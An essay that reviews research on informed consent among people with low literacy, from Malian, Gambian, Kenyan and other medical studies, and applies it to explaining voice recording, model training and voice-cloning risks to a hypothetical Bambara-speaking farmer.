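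Because of these differences, neither 10% nor 96% is a reliable estimate of how many rural Malians understand withdrawal. The vaccine trials show that people who sign with a fingerprint can learn concrete facts, since nearly all of them knew how many injections to expect and that the team would take blood. Reading ability still made some difference. Parents who could sign their names had almost three times the odds of a higher score, though they were probably also younger and more often male.

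### Remembering, recognising and appreciating

A questionnaire can test whether people recall a fact unprompted, recognise it in a list or appreciate what it means for them. Tam and colleagues found that participants did worse on open questions than on multiple choice when asked about the purpose of the research, their freedom to refuse or leave, and the risks. They think open questions measure understanding more accurately, because people have to answer in their own words.

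Appreciation matters most for consent, but hardly any of the questionnaires test it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, respondents scored about 90% on the eleven factual questions but only about 35% on the one question that required an inference, whether they had watched a video or read a form. One question is weak evidence, but Awa could fail in the same way. She might correctly repeat that other people will hear her voice without realizing that this includes what she said about her brother-in-law's debts.

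Asking people whether they have understood is a poor substitute for a test. Amayoa, Nakwagala and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding of Critical Elements of Informed Consent in Genomic Research*, surveyed 123 Ugandan parents and caregivers of children in a study of HIV and tuberculosis. The parents and caregivers rated their own understanding at 91.7% on average but scored 78.7% when tested, and fewer than half reached the level the researchers counted as adequate. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a trial in Argentina where 51% of the patients rated their knowledge as high but only 14% scored high. If the facilitator asks Awa whether everything is clear and she says yes, he learns almost nothing about how much she has understood.

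Understanding also varies with when people are asked for consent. *Quality of informed consent for research participation obtained during labor versus mid-pregnancy* (Kihumuro, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 women in Uganda who had consented in mid-pregnancy with 82 who had consented in early labour. The women who consented in labour scored about 13 points lower. They were not assigned to the two groups at random, so other differences may have contributed, but researchers who ignored timing could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of schooling.

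Translation adds another difficulty. *Readability of health research informed consent forms*, a Tanzanian study, reports that some research terms have no proper translation in local languages. A wrong answer may then mean only that the interpreter chose a bad word. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that trial participants in Botswana did better if they chose to answer in English rather than Setswana, or if they had more education. Those who chose English had probably spent longer at school, so this does not show that Setswana was the obstacle.

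Researchers have rarely studied this. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* and found that only 28 reported which language the participants or the questionnaire used. Some studies tested people before they had consented, and others months or years later. The researchers variously claimed to measure knowledge, recall, comprehension, perception or satisfaction. Only three questionnaires had strong evidence of validity and reliability, and the most widely used one was not among them. Comparing percentages across such studies is therefore risky, and any single figure for "people with low literacy" would mean little.

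### A quiz that spread alarm

The parents in these studies could also react to the test itself. *Incorporating a quiz into informed consent processes* (Molyneux, Gikonyo and colleagues, 2007) reports on a quiz given to 189 people on the Kenyan coast, nearly all mothers, who had agreed to enrol their children in a malaria vaccine trial. The share who answered correctly ranged from 29%, on whether a vaccinated child could still get malaria, to 85%, on whether all the children would receive the malaria vaccine. Between 14% and 45% answered "don't know", depending on the question.

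Only 35% gave the right answer when asked what the research was for. Most of the others who answered said that it was about vaccines or preventing malaria, without mentioning that the researchers were testing whether the vaccine was safe and worked. In later group discussions, many parents showed that they knew it was a trial. Molyneux and colleagues blamed the low figure on the question and how the interviewers asked it. They also suspected that some mothers had said "don't know" in protest, or to get more information from the interviewers and check it against what the vaccine team had told them.

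During the quiz, one mother grew agitated, withdrew her child and demanded the blood sample back because she feared somebody would use it in devil worship. Other parents saw this. Rumours were already widespread, including that the researchers sold the blood and that vaccinated children would die. In discussions with 103 of the mothers, many said the questions had made these fears worse. They had not expected a quiz, and some disliked being taken aside to answer alone, although the interviewers were carefully trained local people.

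The researchers responded with public meetings, where they showed microscope slides and explained what the laboratory did with blood, which they had not covered in depth before. The quiz was a poor measure of what the parents knew, but it uncovered something that mattered to them and that nobody had thought to explain. Finding such gaps is useful for speech data, where collectors can only guess at what a farmer would want to know. Molyneux and colleagues warn against using quiz scores alone to judge what a person understands or to decide who may join. They suggest that a less formal group discussion might have worked as well and caused less worry.

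### Mistaking research for help

Participants have a therapeutic misconception when they mistake research for treatment or do not realise that the treatment may fail. Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants had no such misconception. In the Kenyan quiz, 20% of the mothers believed that the vaccine would certainly protect their children.

Krosin and colleagues reported that a much higher share of the Malian parents, 74%, did not understand that they were in a study rather than receiving therapy, but their table doesn't support this. They counted as wrong the 38 of the 115 parents who answered that the project would determine the cause of malaria, which is also research. Only 47 parents, or 41%, said the project was meant to supply medicine or a cure, which is close to the average in Tam's review.

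Several of the women in Dar es Salaam had the misconception before there was any treatment. They had joined a group for regular check-ups while the researchers prepared for the trial, yet they talked as though protection from HIV was on its way. One, a sex worker like everyone in the group, looked forward to earning more by going without condoms once she had the vaccine. Iseselo and Tarimo judge that the women understood the study fairly well, but they also name the belief that taking part is protective as one of the study's major risks.

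People also make this mistake in studies that don't involve a drug. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that, among people in western Ethiopia who had consented to a malnutrition survey, only 26% knew that its purpose was to collect research data, and 27% knew that they could withdraw. Because they lived in a war zone, they may well have taken questions about food as a sign that food was coming. Of these studies, this one is the closest to recording speech, since the survey only gathered information.

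Awa could make a similar mistake. If a man with a phone comes to her village and asks her about farming, she might take him for someone from the agricultural service, tell him about her failing millet and wait for advice.

### Low scores among people who can read

People with more schooling in rich countries also do badly on these tests. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report a Korean study in which 71% of the participants had been to college, but only 54% understood that doctors should not persuade them to take part. Among 190 Canadian patients in heart, eye and rheumatology trials, between 20% and 66% understood randomisation, depending on the specialty. Among 50 American cancer patients, 20% understood that the treatment had uncertain benefits and extra risks.

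These results make it harder to blame low scores in Mali or Ethiopia on illiteracy alone. If a hospital in Canada accepts the consent of patients who don't know how it chose their treatment, a collector can't fairly turn Awa away for a misunderstanding of the same size. The results suggest that the usual explanations work badly for most people, so both Awa and the patients are owed better ones.

Reading does help in one respect, because people who can read can look up answers in the consent form. Nearly all the questionnaires in the review tested memory, but an Italian study let patients consult the form. Their scores on questions about the benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether they found the right passage. Awa has only her memory of the conversation, so a test some weeks later would matter more for her than one on the same afternoon.

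### What carries over to recorded speech

The results on placebo, randomisation and side effects do not apply to speech data, because collecting it involves no treatment. These scores are among the lowest in the medical literature, so an overall average that includes them makes the prospects for speech data look worse than they are. But randomisation may be hard to understand partly because it has no counterpart in ordinary medical care, and training a model is just as unfamiliar. A project that wants contributors to understand training should therefore probably expect scores nearer to 50% than to 75%.

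The results on purpose, refusal and who is in charge do carry over, since a facilitator has to get each of these across too. After an ordinary explanation, about a quarter of contributors might not realise they were free to refuse, and the share could be much larger in villages like the one in rural Mali. One study is somewhat encouraging about reuse. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska report that 83% of 192 South African parents in a tuberculosis vaccine study answered correctly about storage and use, presumably of their children's samples, within an hour of consenting. Nearly a quarter of the parents had six years of schooling or less.

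Trial findings on how well people understand withdrawal and confidentiality apply only partly to speech recordings, because the correct answers differ. Trial staff teach participants that they may leave at any time and that their information will stay private, but neither promise holds once a speech corpus is public. Someone who had learned both points in a vaccine trial would therefore misunderstand what was happening to her recording.

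## What improves understanding when people do not read?

After a long spoken explanation, most of the Malian parents whom Krosin and colleagues tested did not know that they could withdraw their children at any time. Other teams have tried films, pictures and questioning, sometimes with people who had never been to school. None of these studies involved recordings or AI, but they suggest what Awa's facilitator could do differently.

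### An acted film in the Gambia

The most useful trial took place in two rural areas of the Gambia, where a research centre was recruiting adults for a study of the malaria drug primaquine. The local languages, Mandinka, Fula and Wolof, have no standard written form, so the staff had no translated information sheet to read out. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* reports that the team randomly assigned 311 people, more than three-quarters of whom had no formal schooling, to one of two explanations.

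For one group, field staff gave the usual explanation aloud in 30 to 35 minutes. The staff were native speakers who had learned from the principal investigator how to interpret the English sheet. The other group watched a 19-minute film on a laptop. Members of the research team acted out what happens to participants, a voice-over explained the scenes in the viewer's language, and animations showed side effects that were hard to act, such as dark urine.

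Right after people consented, interviewers gave them a recorded questionnaire with 26 questions, including nine to answer in their own words. The median score was 64% after the film and 40% after the spoken explanation. The film group still scored higher at each of the four weekly follow-up visits.

Women did worse than men. After the researchers adjusted for age, schooling and other factors, a woman's odds of reaching the median were less than a third of a man's. But most of this gap was among people who had not seen the film. In that group, women's median was six points below men's, and one area's median was eleven points below the other's. (These seem to be raw points, since they don't quite match the percentages.) In the film group, both gaps were one point or less. The researchers did not test whether the film had closed the gaps, but it plausibly did, because everyone who watched it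 got the same explanation, while the explanation others got depended on who gave it that day.

The paper is inconsistent about schooling. According to the text, people with formal education scored higher, but the table shows them scoring lower in both groups, so one of the two must have the labels reversed. Schooling made no significant difference once the researchers had allowed for other characteristics. Whichever version is right, people without schooling had a median of at least 66 points after the film and at most 45 without it, so the film clearly improved their understanding.

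Five weeks after the consent session, the team held group discussions with 119 of the participants. Most of those who had heard the spoken explanation thought it morally wrong to leave before the study ended, while most of those who had seen the film said they were free to go. One participant had always assumed that leaving would make the doctors angry, but learned from the film that people could leave without giving a reason. People who had seen the film could often name side effects, and one man compared one of these, dark urine, to *wonjo*, a red hibiscus drink. Most of those who had heard the spoken explanation could not describe any risks.

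With the film, people in the discussions still gave free medical care as the reason to join, and a few also wanted fertiliser or school fees. The research centre had worked in the Gambia for more than 60 years, so the participants were already familiar with research. Awa would have no such experience of speech data, so a film might help her less.

A mistake in a film also reaches everyone who watches it. *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) describes how a Gambian team checked its film. Three professional translators recorded the script, and three other native speakers compared the recordings with the English. Even so, reviewers of the first version found that one narrator had said "lower abdominal pain" for "abdominal pain", and that nausea was missing. When 42 volunteers tried the corrected film, about 10%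 objected to the dialect of Fula. The volunteers also scored close to zero on one of the questions about randomisation, so acting out a concept does not guarantee that people will understand it.

### Two trials that found no gain

Mwaturura, Simms and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and effectiveness of a study information video*, tested a film in Zimbabwe on 921 people aged 18 to 24 who were invited to join a health survey. The average score was 25.4 out of 30 for both those given the film and those given a paper information sheet. The researchers had set out to show only that the film was no worse than paper, and they did.

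*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in the United States that randomised 1,535 visitors to a study's website. All got an 11-page text. Three-quarters also got a video of about 13 minutes in which a doctor, an actor playing a patient, or an animation presented the same information. The videos did not raise the share who joined the study or the comprehension scores of those who did.

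| | Gambia | Zimbabwe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over three-quarters had no formal schooling | About 90% had secondary schooling | All could read English and had a smartphone |
| Explanation without a film | Staff interpreted an English sheet aloud | Researchers usually read out a sheet in the participant's language | An 11-page text on a screen |
| Result without a film | Median of 40% | Average of 85% | 87% got at least 5 of 7 right |
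| Result with a film | Median of 64% | Average of 85% | 84% to 87% got at least 5 of 7 right |

Literacy surely explains part of the difference, especially in the American trial, where the video could only repeat what people had been able to read. But most of the Zimbabweans in the paper group chose to have the researcher read the sheet to them instead of reading it themselves, and they could stop him to ask questions. Mwaturura and colleagues found no link between schooling and scores, but only 39 of their participants had stopped at primary school, too few to show much.

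The quality of the ordinary explanation differed more. Shona and Ndebele, the two main local languages in the Zimbabwean trial, have a written form, so the researchers could read out an agreed translation. The Gambian staff had to find the words themselves each time. The Zimbabwean researchers also knew that they were in a trial of consent, and Mwaturura and colleagues admit that they may have explained the sheet with more care than usual. The Gambian film was therefore compared with a weaker explanation. Some of its advantage may have come from fixed wording, which a sound recording would provide at lower cost, but the Gambian team did not test a recording without pictures.

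The tests were also too easy to show much improvement. In Zimbabwe, 26 of the 30 questions had yes-or-no answers, so someone who guessed every answer would have scored about 14. The average participant missed fewer than five questions. In the American trial, 87% of the people who had only the text reached the pass mark, so the videos could have helped at most the other 13% to pass. Gouda and colleagues tested only people who had agreed to join, so the results probably leave out anyone the text had confused or put off.

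The weak comparison and the easy tests together probably explain more of the difference than literacy does. The Gambian result is the relevant one for a collector in Mali, because his facilitators would improvise in Bambara just as the Gambian staff improvised in Fula.

Among people who can read, films have mixed results. *Improving patient understanding of intravenous zoledronic acid treatment using an audiovisual resource* (2026), a study of a bone drug, cites a review in which 15 of 27 audiovisual aids improved comprehension. Plain wording can matter as much as the medium. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) gave 334 Americans one of three written forms for the same stroke trial. People given the original 21-page form scored 66%, those given a plainly worded 14-page version scored 79%, and those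 given a three-page summary scored 69%. A facilitator who cuts the explanation to two sentences to spare Awa would probably lose most of the benefit of plain words.

The Zimbabwean film did affect people in ways the score did not measure. Viewers noticed the finger prick more than listeners did, and some worried about it, which is what an explanation of risks should achieve. They also said that seeing real staff in familiar places convinced them the study was not a hoax. Such trust calls for some caution, because a film could make a careless project look just as trustworthy.

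### Pictures and the person holding them

A flip chart is cheaper than a film and needs no battery. *Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of informing 30 pregnant women in rural Uganda, half of whom had not finished primary school. In the first week a researcher read the information sheet aloud, in the second she presented 21 illustrated slides on a flip chart, and in the third she played a phone video of somebody reading out the sheet like a newsreader.

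Two days later, the women who had seen the video scored highest on five factual questions, with 93 out of 100, compared with 85 for the flip chart and 77 for reading aloud. (The paper's abstract says the flip chart scored best, which contradicts its table.) Each group had only about ten women, and they were not randomly assigned, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The women's preferences are more informative. After seeing all three methods, 19 of the 30 liked the flip chart best, because the pictures showed each step and, as one woman explained, she could interrupt with a question. The newsreader video had few pictures and no pauses.

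Pictures can also help the person who is explaining. Sastry, Pisal and colleagues (2004), in *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, sat in on group sessions at an antenatal clinic in Pune, where counsellors prepared women to decide on an HIV test. The counsellors often left things out, and covered confidentiality and the risk of stigma in fewer than a tenth of the sessions. The researchers then put up posters, each with one message, which also reminded the counsellors what to cover. The share of sessions with adequate coverage rose from 30% to 68%. The share of women who understood at least six of eight key points rose from 38% to 72%, and then to 96% after an individual talk with a flip chart.

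The share of women who knew what would happen if they refused the test rose from 19% to 75% after the group session alone. That is a large change, though part of it may come from the counsellors' growing experience, since the study has no control group, or from the women answering the same questions twice within two hours. Awa's facilitator would also have to explain the consequences of refusing.

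Drawings also help some people who can read. In *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety*, about 300 elderly heart patients had either the usual consent talk or one with a comic. The comic group got 12.8 of 14 questions right, compared with 11.3 for the others. Patients with impaired memory or thinking gained the most.

Some projects already use pictures or sound alone. In *Neurodevelopmental problems in pre-school children in rural Western Cape, South Africa*, researchers gave mothers an illustrated booklet that an ethics committee had approved for use without the full text. *SUCCEED Africa*, the plan for a study of psychosis care in four countries, has researchers play a recording of the translated information sheet to people with low literacy, with a witness and someone to answer questions present. Both methods are sensible, but neither a committee's approval nor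 a good recording is evidence that people understand. The closest evidence comes from the Gambian film, which combined sound with acting.

### Asking people to explain it back

In teach-back, the facilitator asks people to say in their own words what they have agreed to, then explains again whatever they missed. This shows the facilitator what they have understood, which a film or a flip chart cannot do. *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment* describes using teach-back with a form in simple language. Researchers read the form aloud word for word, leave time for questions, check a few points, and go over the ones people got wrong until they understand.

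*Using iterative learning to improve understanding during the informed consent process* (Campbell, Susser and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar method, used in a South African study of genes and schizophrenia. The study is a useful parallel for speech data because Xhosa had no words for some of the concepts, so the translators had to coin phrases. Nurses explained the study to 528 people with schizophrenia and 528 without, asked them ten questions, many of them open-ended, and corrected their mistakes. At first, 55% of those with schizophrenia and 33% of the others scored too low to join. After one round of correction, 7% and 2.5% did, and everybody passed within two further rounds. The process took 15 to 30 minutes.

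These figures probably overstate how much people understood. The nurses asked the same questions again right after giving the answers, so some people may have just repeated what they had heard. The nurses were also trying to recruit the people whose answers they scored. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how well a second explanation without the questions would have worked.

On the first test, before any correction, people's scores varied more with the nurse who had explained the study than with their schooling. The best nurse's participants scored 3.4 points higher out of 20 than the weakest nurse's, after adjustment for other differences, while secondary schooling was associated with a 1.4-point higher score. If the people one facilitator recruits for a speech project keep failing the same question, he needs more training, and the project should not attribute the failures to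 their lack of schooling.

In a study in Malawi, a story improved understanding of a clinical trial more than repeating the standard information did. *Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations* (Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues, 2012) describes how 36 women were invited back after taking part in a trial of a gel against HIV and scoring badly on questions about its methods. Half of them heard the standard information again. The other half heard a story about a company testing a new fertiliser on potato farmers. The farmers drew numbers from a hat to decide which of two identical-looking kinds of bag they would take home, one of which contained a useless filler. A presenter showed pictures, linked each part of the story to the gel trial, and had women who had understood repeat it to the others. Afterwards, 13 of the 18 women who heard the story scored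 at least 75%, and none of the other 18 did.

The trial was small, the test came the same day, and the women had already learned the results of the gel trial. The story session also lasted about half an hour longer and included pictures and discussion, so the gain may not be due to the story. But the women did reason with it. One argued that the farmers should get the fertiliser at half price because they had helped to develop it. Of the 13 women in this group who had used the dummy gel in the earlier trial, eight said they felt cheated when they found out, because they had believed that it protected them.

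The wider evidence on teach-back is weaker. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of studies with adult patients that found no consistent gain in knowledge, and rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty. Researchers also use the term for different methods, some of which include pictures or demonstrations. Those studies mostly concern managing an illness, where people have to remember instructions and apply them at home. Consent is less demanding, since the person has to understand a few points well enough to decide.

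Some evidence suggests that longer discussion improves understanding. Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials by Nishimura and colleagues, in which extended discussion raised understanding scores by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Multimedia raised them by 0.30, but the margin of error included no gain. Nearly all of the trials took place in countries where most people can read.

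No form of questioning can work if people do not understand the words. Some of the Zimbabweans did not understand the official Shona phrase for "risks and discomfort", and one of the Ndebele speakers said the form was not in the simple Ndebele people use on WhatsApp. In *Beyond translations, perspectives for researchers to consider to enhance comprehension*, a review of 50 studies, Busisiwe, Seeley and colleagues (2023) urge researchers in sub-Saharan Africa to go beyond literal translation and find out how participants understand the terms.

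### How quickly people forget

Almost all of these scores come from the first hours or days. The Gambian team followed people for four weeks and used the decline to estimate how long it would take for half of each group to fall below half their starting score. They estimated 67.0 days for those who had seen the film and 40.6 days for the others. Both estimates extend past the follow-up period, so they assume that people would go on forgetting in the same pattern. The team also asked the same questions at every visit, which may have refreshed people's memories and made the decline look slower than it would be without repeat visits.

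Even if the reported results are accurate, the film only delays forgetting. Its viewers started with a score of 64%, and half of that is 32%, less than the other group knew on the first day. The bone-drug study cites a review of 29 pooled trials, which also showed better immediate recall after audiovisual aids but mixed results later.

This may be good enough for a drug trial that lasts six weeks. But Awa's recording could be used to train models for years, and she might hear of a new use long after she has forgotten whom to call. The most important time to remind her is just before the project publishes the files, because until then she can still have hers removed. Returning to the village at that point, playing the explanation again and asking each contributor whether they still agree would be a sensible use of the Gambian finding.

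### What it would cost, and who would still be left out

For a project like RobotsMali's, the evidence supports a recorded explanation in Bambara, with acted scenes or pictures, followed by a conversation in which the facilitator asks open questions and corrects misunderstandings. The recording keeps the wording the same in every village. Nobody has tested the whole combination, and only the film has done well in a sizeable randomised trial with people who mostly had no schooling.

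The film does not have to be expensive. Mwaturura and colleagues spent about US$500 on theirs, with two versions in each of three languages, though their own staff acted in it and made the animations. A flip chart would presumably cost less.

The larger burden is time, which depends on what the new method replaces. The Gambian film was shorter than the explanation it replaced, but consent with the Zimbabwean film took nearly 12 minutes, compared with just over four on paper. If questions and corrections added half an hour for each of RobotsMali's 512 speakers, the facilitators would need 256 extra hours. The laboratory's transcribers needed 36 hours of labour for each hour of Bambara, so the extra time is about as much work as transcribing seven hours of the 612-hour collection. A project that can pay for transcription can therefore also pay for these conversations.

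Some people would still be left out. Three in ten of the film's viewers in the Gambian discussion groups did not describe it as clear and easy to understand. One wanted to be able to ask someone questions, and another was bored by the repetition. Quizzing can frighten people, as it did the mothers on the Kenyan coast, so a facilitator should raise the questions in conversation. Speakers of a minority dialect may need their own recording, and a small project may not have the money or the speakers to make one.

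The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with disabilities. The Gambian study excluded anyone with an obvious visual, communication or cognitive impairment. A blind farmer could follow the voice-over but not the acting. A sound recording would be no use to a Deaf signer, who would need a film in her own sign language and a signer present to answer questions.

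## How can model training be explained in a language without writing?

Films and teach-back help people understand an explanation, but somebody first has to decide what to explain. Awa's facilitator must work out which facts about model training matter to her, then find Bambara words for ideas he probably learned in French.

### What Awa needs to hear

Awa needs some idea of what other people will be able to do once she has spoken into the phone, but none of the accounts of consent discussed earlier requires her to know how training works. Five facts cover what she needs to know. The project will keep her recording and copy it. A machine will learn from it. Strangers, including companies, may use it. People may recognise her voice or imitate it. After a certain point, nobody can undo all of this.

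Most of these facts are easy to state, but voice imitation has become so much easier that a facilitator may not know what is now possible. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study of speech recognition for people with a speech disorder, explains that current software can clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. *X-Voice* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a free, downloadable model that makes a cloned voice speak 30 languages. The model needs no transcript of the sample, so the fact that hardly anyone writes Bambara does not protect Awa. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* reports an experiment in which the typical listener took a real voice and its clone for the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 11% for two different people who sounded alike.

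Removing Awa's name doesn't fully hide her, and neither does software that disguises voices. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (Dufour, Magron and colleagues, 2026) tested such software on nearly 5,000 speakers. Some were easy to identify afterwards and others hard, but who was at risk changed with the software, the attacker's method and the amount of speech. A facilitator therefore can't tell Awa how easy she would be to identify. Her words could also give her away. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that speakers in a well-known collection of read-aloud books could be identified by vocabulary alone, however well software disguised their voices. In a second collection, which included spontaneous speech, this worked for only a few people. Awa's vocabulary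 is probably not distinctive, but she might reveal who she is by mentioning her village and her brother-in-law.

*Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, lists voice cloning and biometric profiling among the misuses its collectors try to prevent. Under Millum and Bromwich's duty of disclosure, a project like this has to warn its speakers about these risks.

The facilitator must also admit what nobody knows. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) points out that even a system's designers can't predict exactly how one person's style will show up in its output. A collector may be tempted to leave out facts that are hard to explain. In *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (2026), the researchers did not tell women with low literacy that their interviewer was an AI system, because explaining it properly might have required extra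 training. They acknowledge that this limited the women's consent. Leaving out such a fact can change a person's decision. Interviewees in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) believed that many people whose data train AI don't know it and would refuse if they did. This is only their opinion, but a collector has no evidence that these people would agree.

### What genetic researchers told parents

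The closest tested precedent is genomic research, which studies very large numbers of genetic differences across many people. Like model training, it uses a method most participants have never heard of, shares their data with other researchers and allows uses nobody has planned. MalariaGEN, a research network with sites in 11 African and two Asian countries, compared the genes of children who had severe malaria with those of healthy children from the same places.

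For *Understandings of genomic research in developing countries* (2015), Traore, Bull and colleagues interviewed 55 parents in Mali in Bambara, most of them within two days of enrolling a child in genomic research, and watched four consent sessions. The recruiters understood the genetics in the information sheet but had great difficulty explaining it in Bambara. With parents of sick children, they explained it briefly or not at all. One father admitted that he had claimed to understand so that the recruiter would not start again.

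Many parents thought the study was medical care or charity. One believed that a machine would read the blood and choose the right drug. Some parents of the healthy children, who were not being treated, took the study for a public health campaign. Others understood the genetics. One father connected it with his own family, where one child had been in hospital three times with severe malaria and some of the others were rarely ill. Another had heard about genes but was "not convinced", because he thought illness was a matter of luck. He understood the idea well enough to disagree with it, and a person can consent to research whose theory he thinks is wrong. Awa might likewise doubt that a machine could follow Bambara and still agree.

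Traore and colleagues note that before parents could make sense of genomics, they had to understand that this was research, that the blood was for research, and that the researchers were looking for inherited differences. A similar order would suit Awa. She first needs to know that the man is not from the agricultural service, then that he will keep the recording after he leaves, and then that it will help to build software. If he starts with how machines learn, which she needs least, she may lose patience before he gets to the rest.

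The parents' own worries were more concrete. The recruiters specifically addressed rumours that researchers sold blood, and most parents accepted that the researchers would not sell it. One father asked whether the blood would also be used for AIDS research. When the doctor told him it was for malaria only, the father said they could take as much as they wanted. He relied on a limit to future use, and a project that plans to publish under an open licence can't offer Awa that kind of limit.

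Researchers in Ghana spent more time on the explanation. *Seeking consent to genetic and genomic research in a rural Ghanaian setting* (Tindana, Bull and colleagues, 2012) describes five large community meetings and seven smaller ones with women's groups. Neither of the two main local languages had a word for "gene", and one researcher said explaining it would take about a page. At the meetings, staff spoke of the thing in the blood that makes people different and shows who belongs to the same family. The chiefs laughed at some of the staff's attempts and supplied better words.

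Most mothers could follow this because they knew of diseases that run in families. They understood why the researchers wanted blood from both sick and healthy children, but not the methods. Data sharing was even harder to understand. When a researcher raised it at a community meeting, somebody asked, "is it wireless, is it like TV?" So the interviewers asked mothers about leftover blood instead. The mothers thought researchers could use it in new studies without asking again, though one wanted to hear the results. Tindana and colleagues also cite a Ugandan study in which 95% of participants accepted reuse without fresh consent if an ethics committee approved.

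These answers support open speech data less than they seem to. As Tindana and colleagues point out, questions about blood are an imperfect substitute for questions about data, and no mother raised the possibility that data might be stored and reused indefinitely. The mothers also trusted a local research centre that had worked in the district since 1989, and an independent committee controlled who received the genetic data. A corpus that anyone can download has no such committee, so the Ghanaian answers support reuse under supervision at most.

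### Finding words without a text

Translating a word does not always explain the idea. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025), a study of a project that collected information about food around the world, reports that contributors' local helpers found the translated consent form readable but not understandable, and the team had to explain terms such as "cookies". CLEAR Global, an organisation that collects voice data, defines a model in *5. Recording and validation* as a computer-based system that has used data to learn patterns. This is plain English, but a Bambara speaker who has no word for "model" may not have one for "data" or "pattern" in this sense either.

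In workshops with the Banjara community, Reitmaier and colleagues instead compared the software to a small child who picks up phrases by hearing them often. This also explained why the software makes childish mistakes. The comparison describes learning well but doesn't explain that, unlike a child, a model can be copied and given to a thousand strangers. To explain copying, Awa's facilitator might compare her recording to seed, since a farmer who gives seed away can't take it back once others have sown it. But this may suggest that she will get a share of the harvest. A project needs to check any comparison with a few people from the area before relying on it.

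Reitmaier and colleagues cite the scholar Walter Ong, who observed that a purely oral language may have a term for speech but none for a single "word". A facilitator who says that the machine learns Bambara words may therefore confuse people. The facilitator could instead say that it learns to follow what people say.

Some research teams have built a vocabulary before recruiting participants. Traore and colleagues took their Bambara terms for "gene" and "heredity" from a lexicon made by Mali's National Institute of Local Languages. Busisiwe and colleagues reviewed a Kenyan programme that developed a dictionary of research terms and a Tanzanian project that used focus groups to improve translations for HIV trials. A speech project could ask elders, radio presenters and children how they would describe the machine.

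Researchers can also check a translation without writing it down. One speaker can record the explanation from a list of points, and another who has not seen the list can listen and retell it to the researchers in French. The researchers can then find anything missing or changed, as reviewers did with the Gambian film. The project can play the corrected recording in every village where people speak that dialect.

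Robinson (2009), in *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world*, warns against fixed scripts. Robinson, a linguist who spent a year with the Dupaningan Agta, a group of foragers in the northern Philippines, found that reading a text aloud can make it harder to follow. Robinson prefers a checklist of what to cover, which leaves the researcher free to choose the wording. In the Gambian trial, however, improvised explanations left people knowing less. A recording made in ordinary speech avoids most of the problem Robinson describes, and the facilitator can use a checklist for the conversation afterwards.

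### Showing instead of telling

The Banjara workshops also showed the limits of explaining with an image. People were starting to understand how the software learned, but the young people who went on collecting recordings were unsure how their work related to a real tool. Reitmaier and colleagues thought a working example would help, so they used the recordings they had to build an app that finds a photograph from a spoken description. Eight people who had not contributed recordings tried it, and in 73 of 99 attempts the right photograph was among the first five results. At a later workshop, community members suggested using such an app to find a song by describing it or speaking its first line.

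This shows that they understood what the software was for. They learned nothing from the app about who else might get the recordings, and Reitmaier and colleagues did not test that. A demonstration also has to suit people who don't read. A speech recogniser turns Awa's speech into text, so even if it worked perfectly, she would see only marks on a screen. A tool that answers with a picture or a sound would mean more to her.

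Copying is easier to show. The facilitator can record himself, send the recording to a colleague's phone, delete it from his own, and have the colleague play it. This takes a minute and shows that a recording can be copied and that deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

The facilitator could use a cloned voice to show imitation, but he should clone his own, because Awa has not yet agreed to have hers copied. Microsoft requires a recorded statement from the speaker before a customer may create a synthetic version of their voice. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), participants who heard their own voices cloned by one service were variously amused, scared and disappointed, and several felt that it had flattened or changed their accents. Clones from another service impressed them more. If the facilitator's Bambara clone sounds like a robot, Awa may conclude that a clone of her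 voice couldn't fool anyone, so he would have to tell her that others can make better ones.

### Consent from people who have never seen the internet

Robinson told the Dupaningan Agta that the aim was a dictionary, although the project also included a grammar and a collection of texts. Before recording anyone, Robinson asked permission to share the recording with "my companions". People always agreed and showed little interest in the question. They had never seen the internet, and Robinson later regretted not explaining that the recordings would go into an archive or that they might go online.

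Robinson quotes another linguist, Claire Bowern, who holds that people who have never used the internet can't give informed consent to having material put there. Robinson replies that keeping the material offline also means deciding for them, and that linguists willingly write grammars with people who don't know what a relative clause is. On this view, people don't need to understand the internet to consent to having material put there.

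The comparison with relative clauses doesn't work, because a speaker who has never heard of the internet may have the wrong idea of who can listen to her recording, while not knowing about relative clauses takes away none of her control over it. Robinson's practical proposal avoids this problem by asking who may see the material. The possible answers range from nobody or only the speaker, to part of the community, to the whole community and the researcher's colleagues, to everyone. Awa can answer without knowing what a server is, as long as she understands that "everyone" includes people beyond the surrounding villages.

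For model training, the question is incomplete because it covers who may listen but not what they may do with the recording. Robinson wrote before anyone could clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. A person who agreed in 2009 that everyone could hear her story had not considered that a machine might use her voice to tell a different one. *Clontract*, which describes software for checking voice-acting contracts, reports that recordings made a decade earlier have similarly exposed professional voice actors to cloning and reuse. Awa therefore needs a second question about which uses she would accept.

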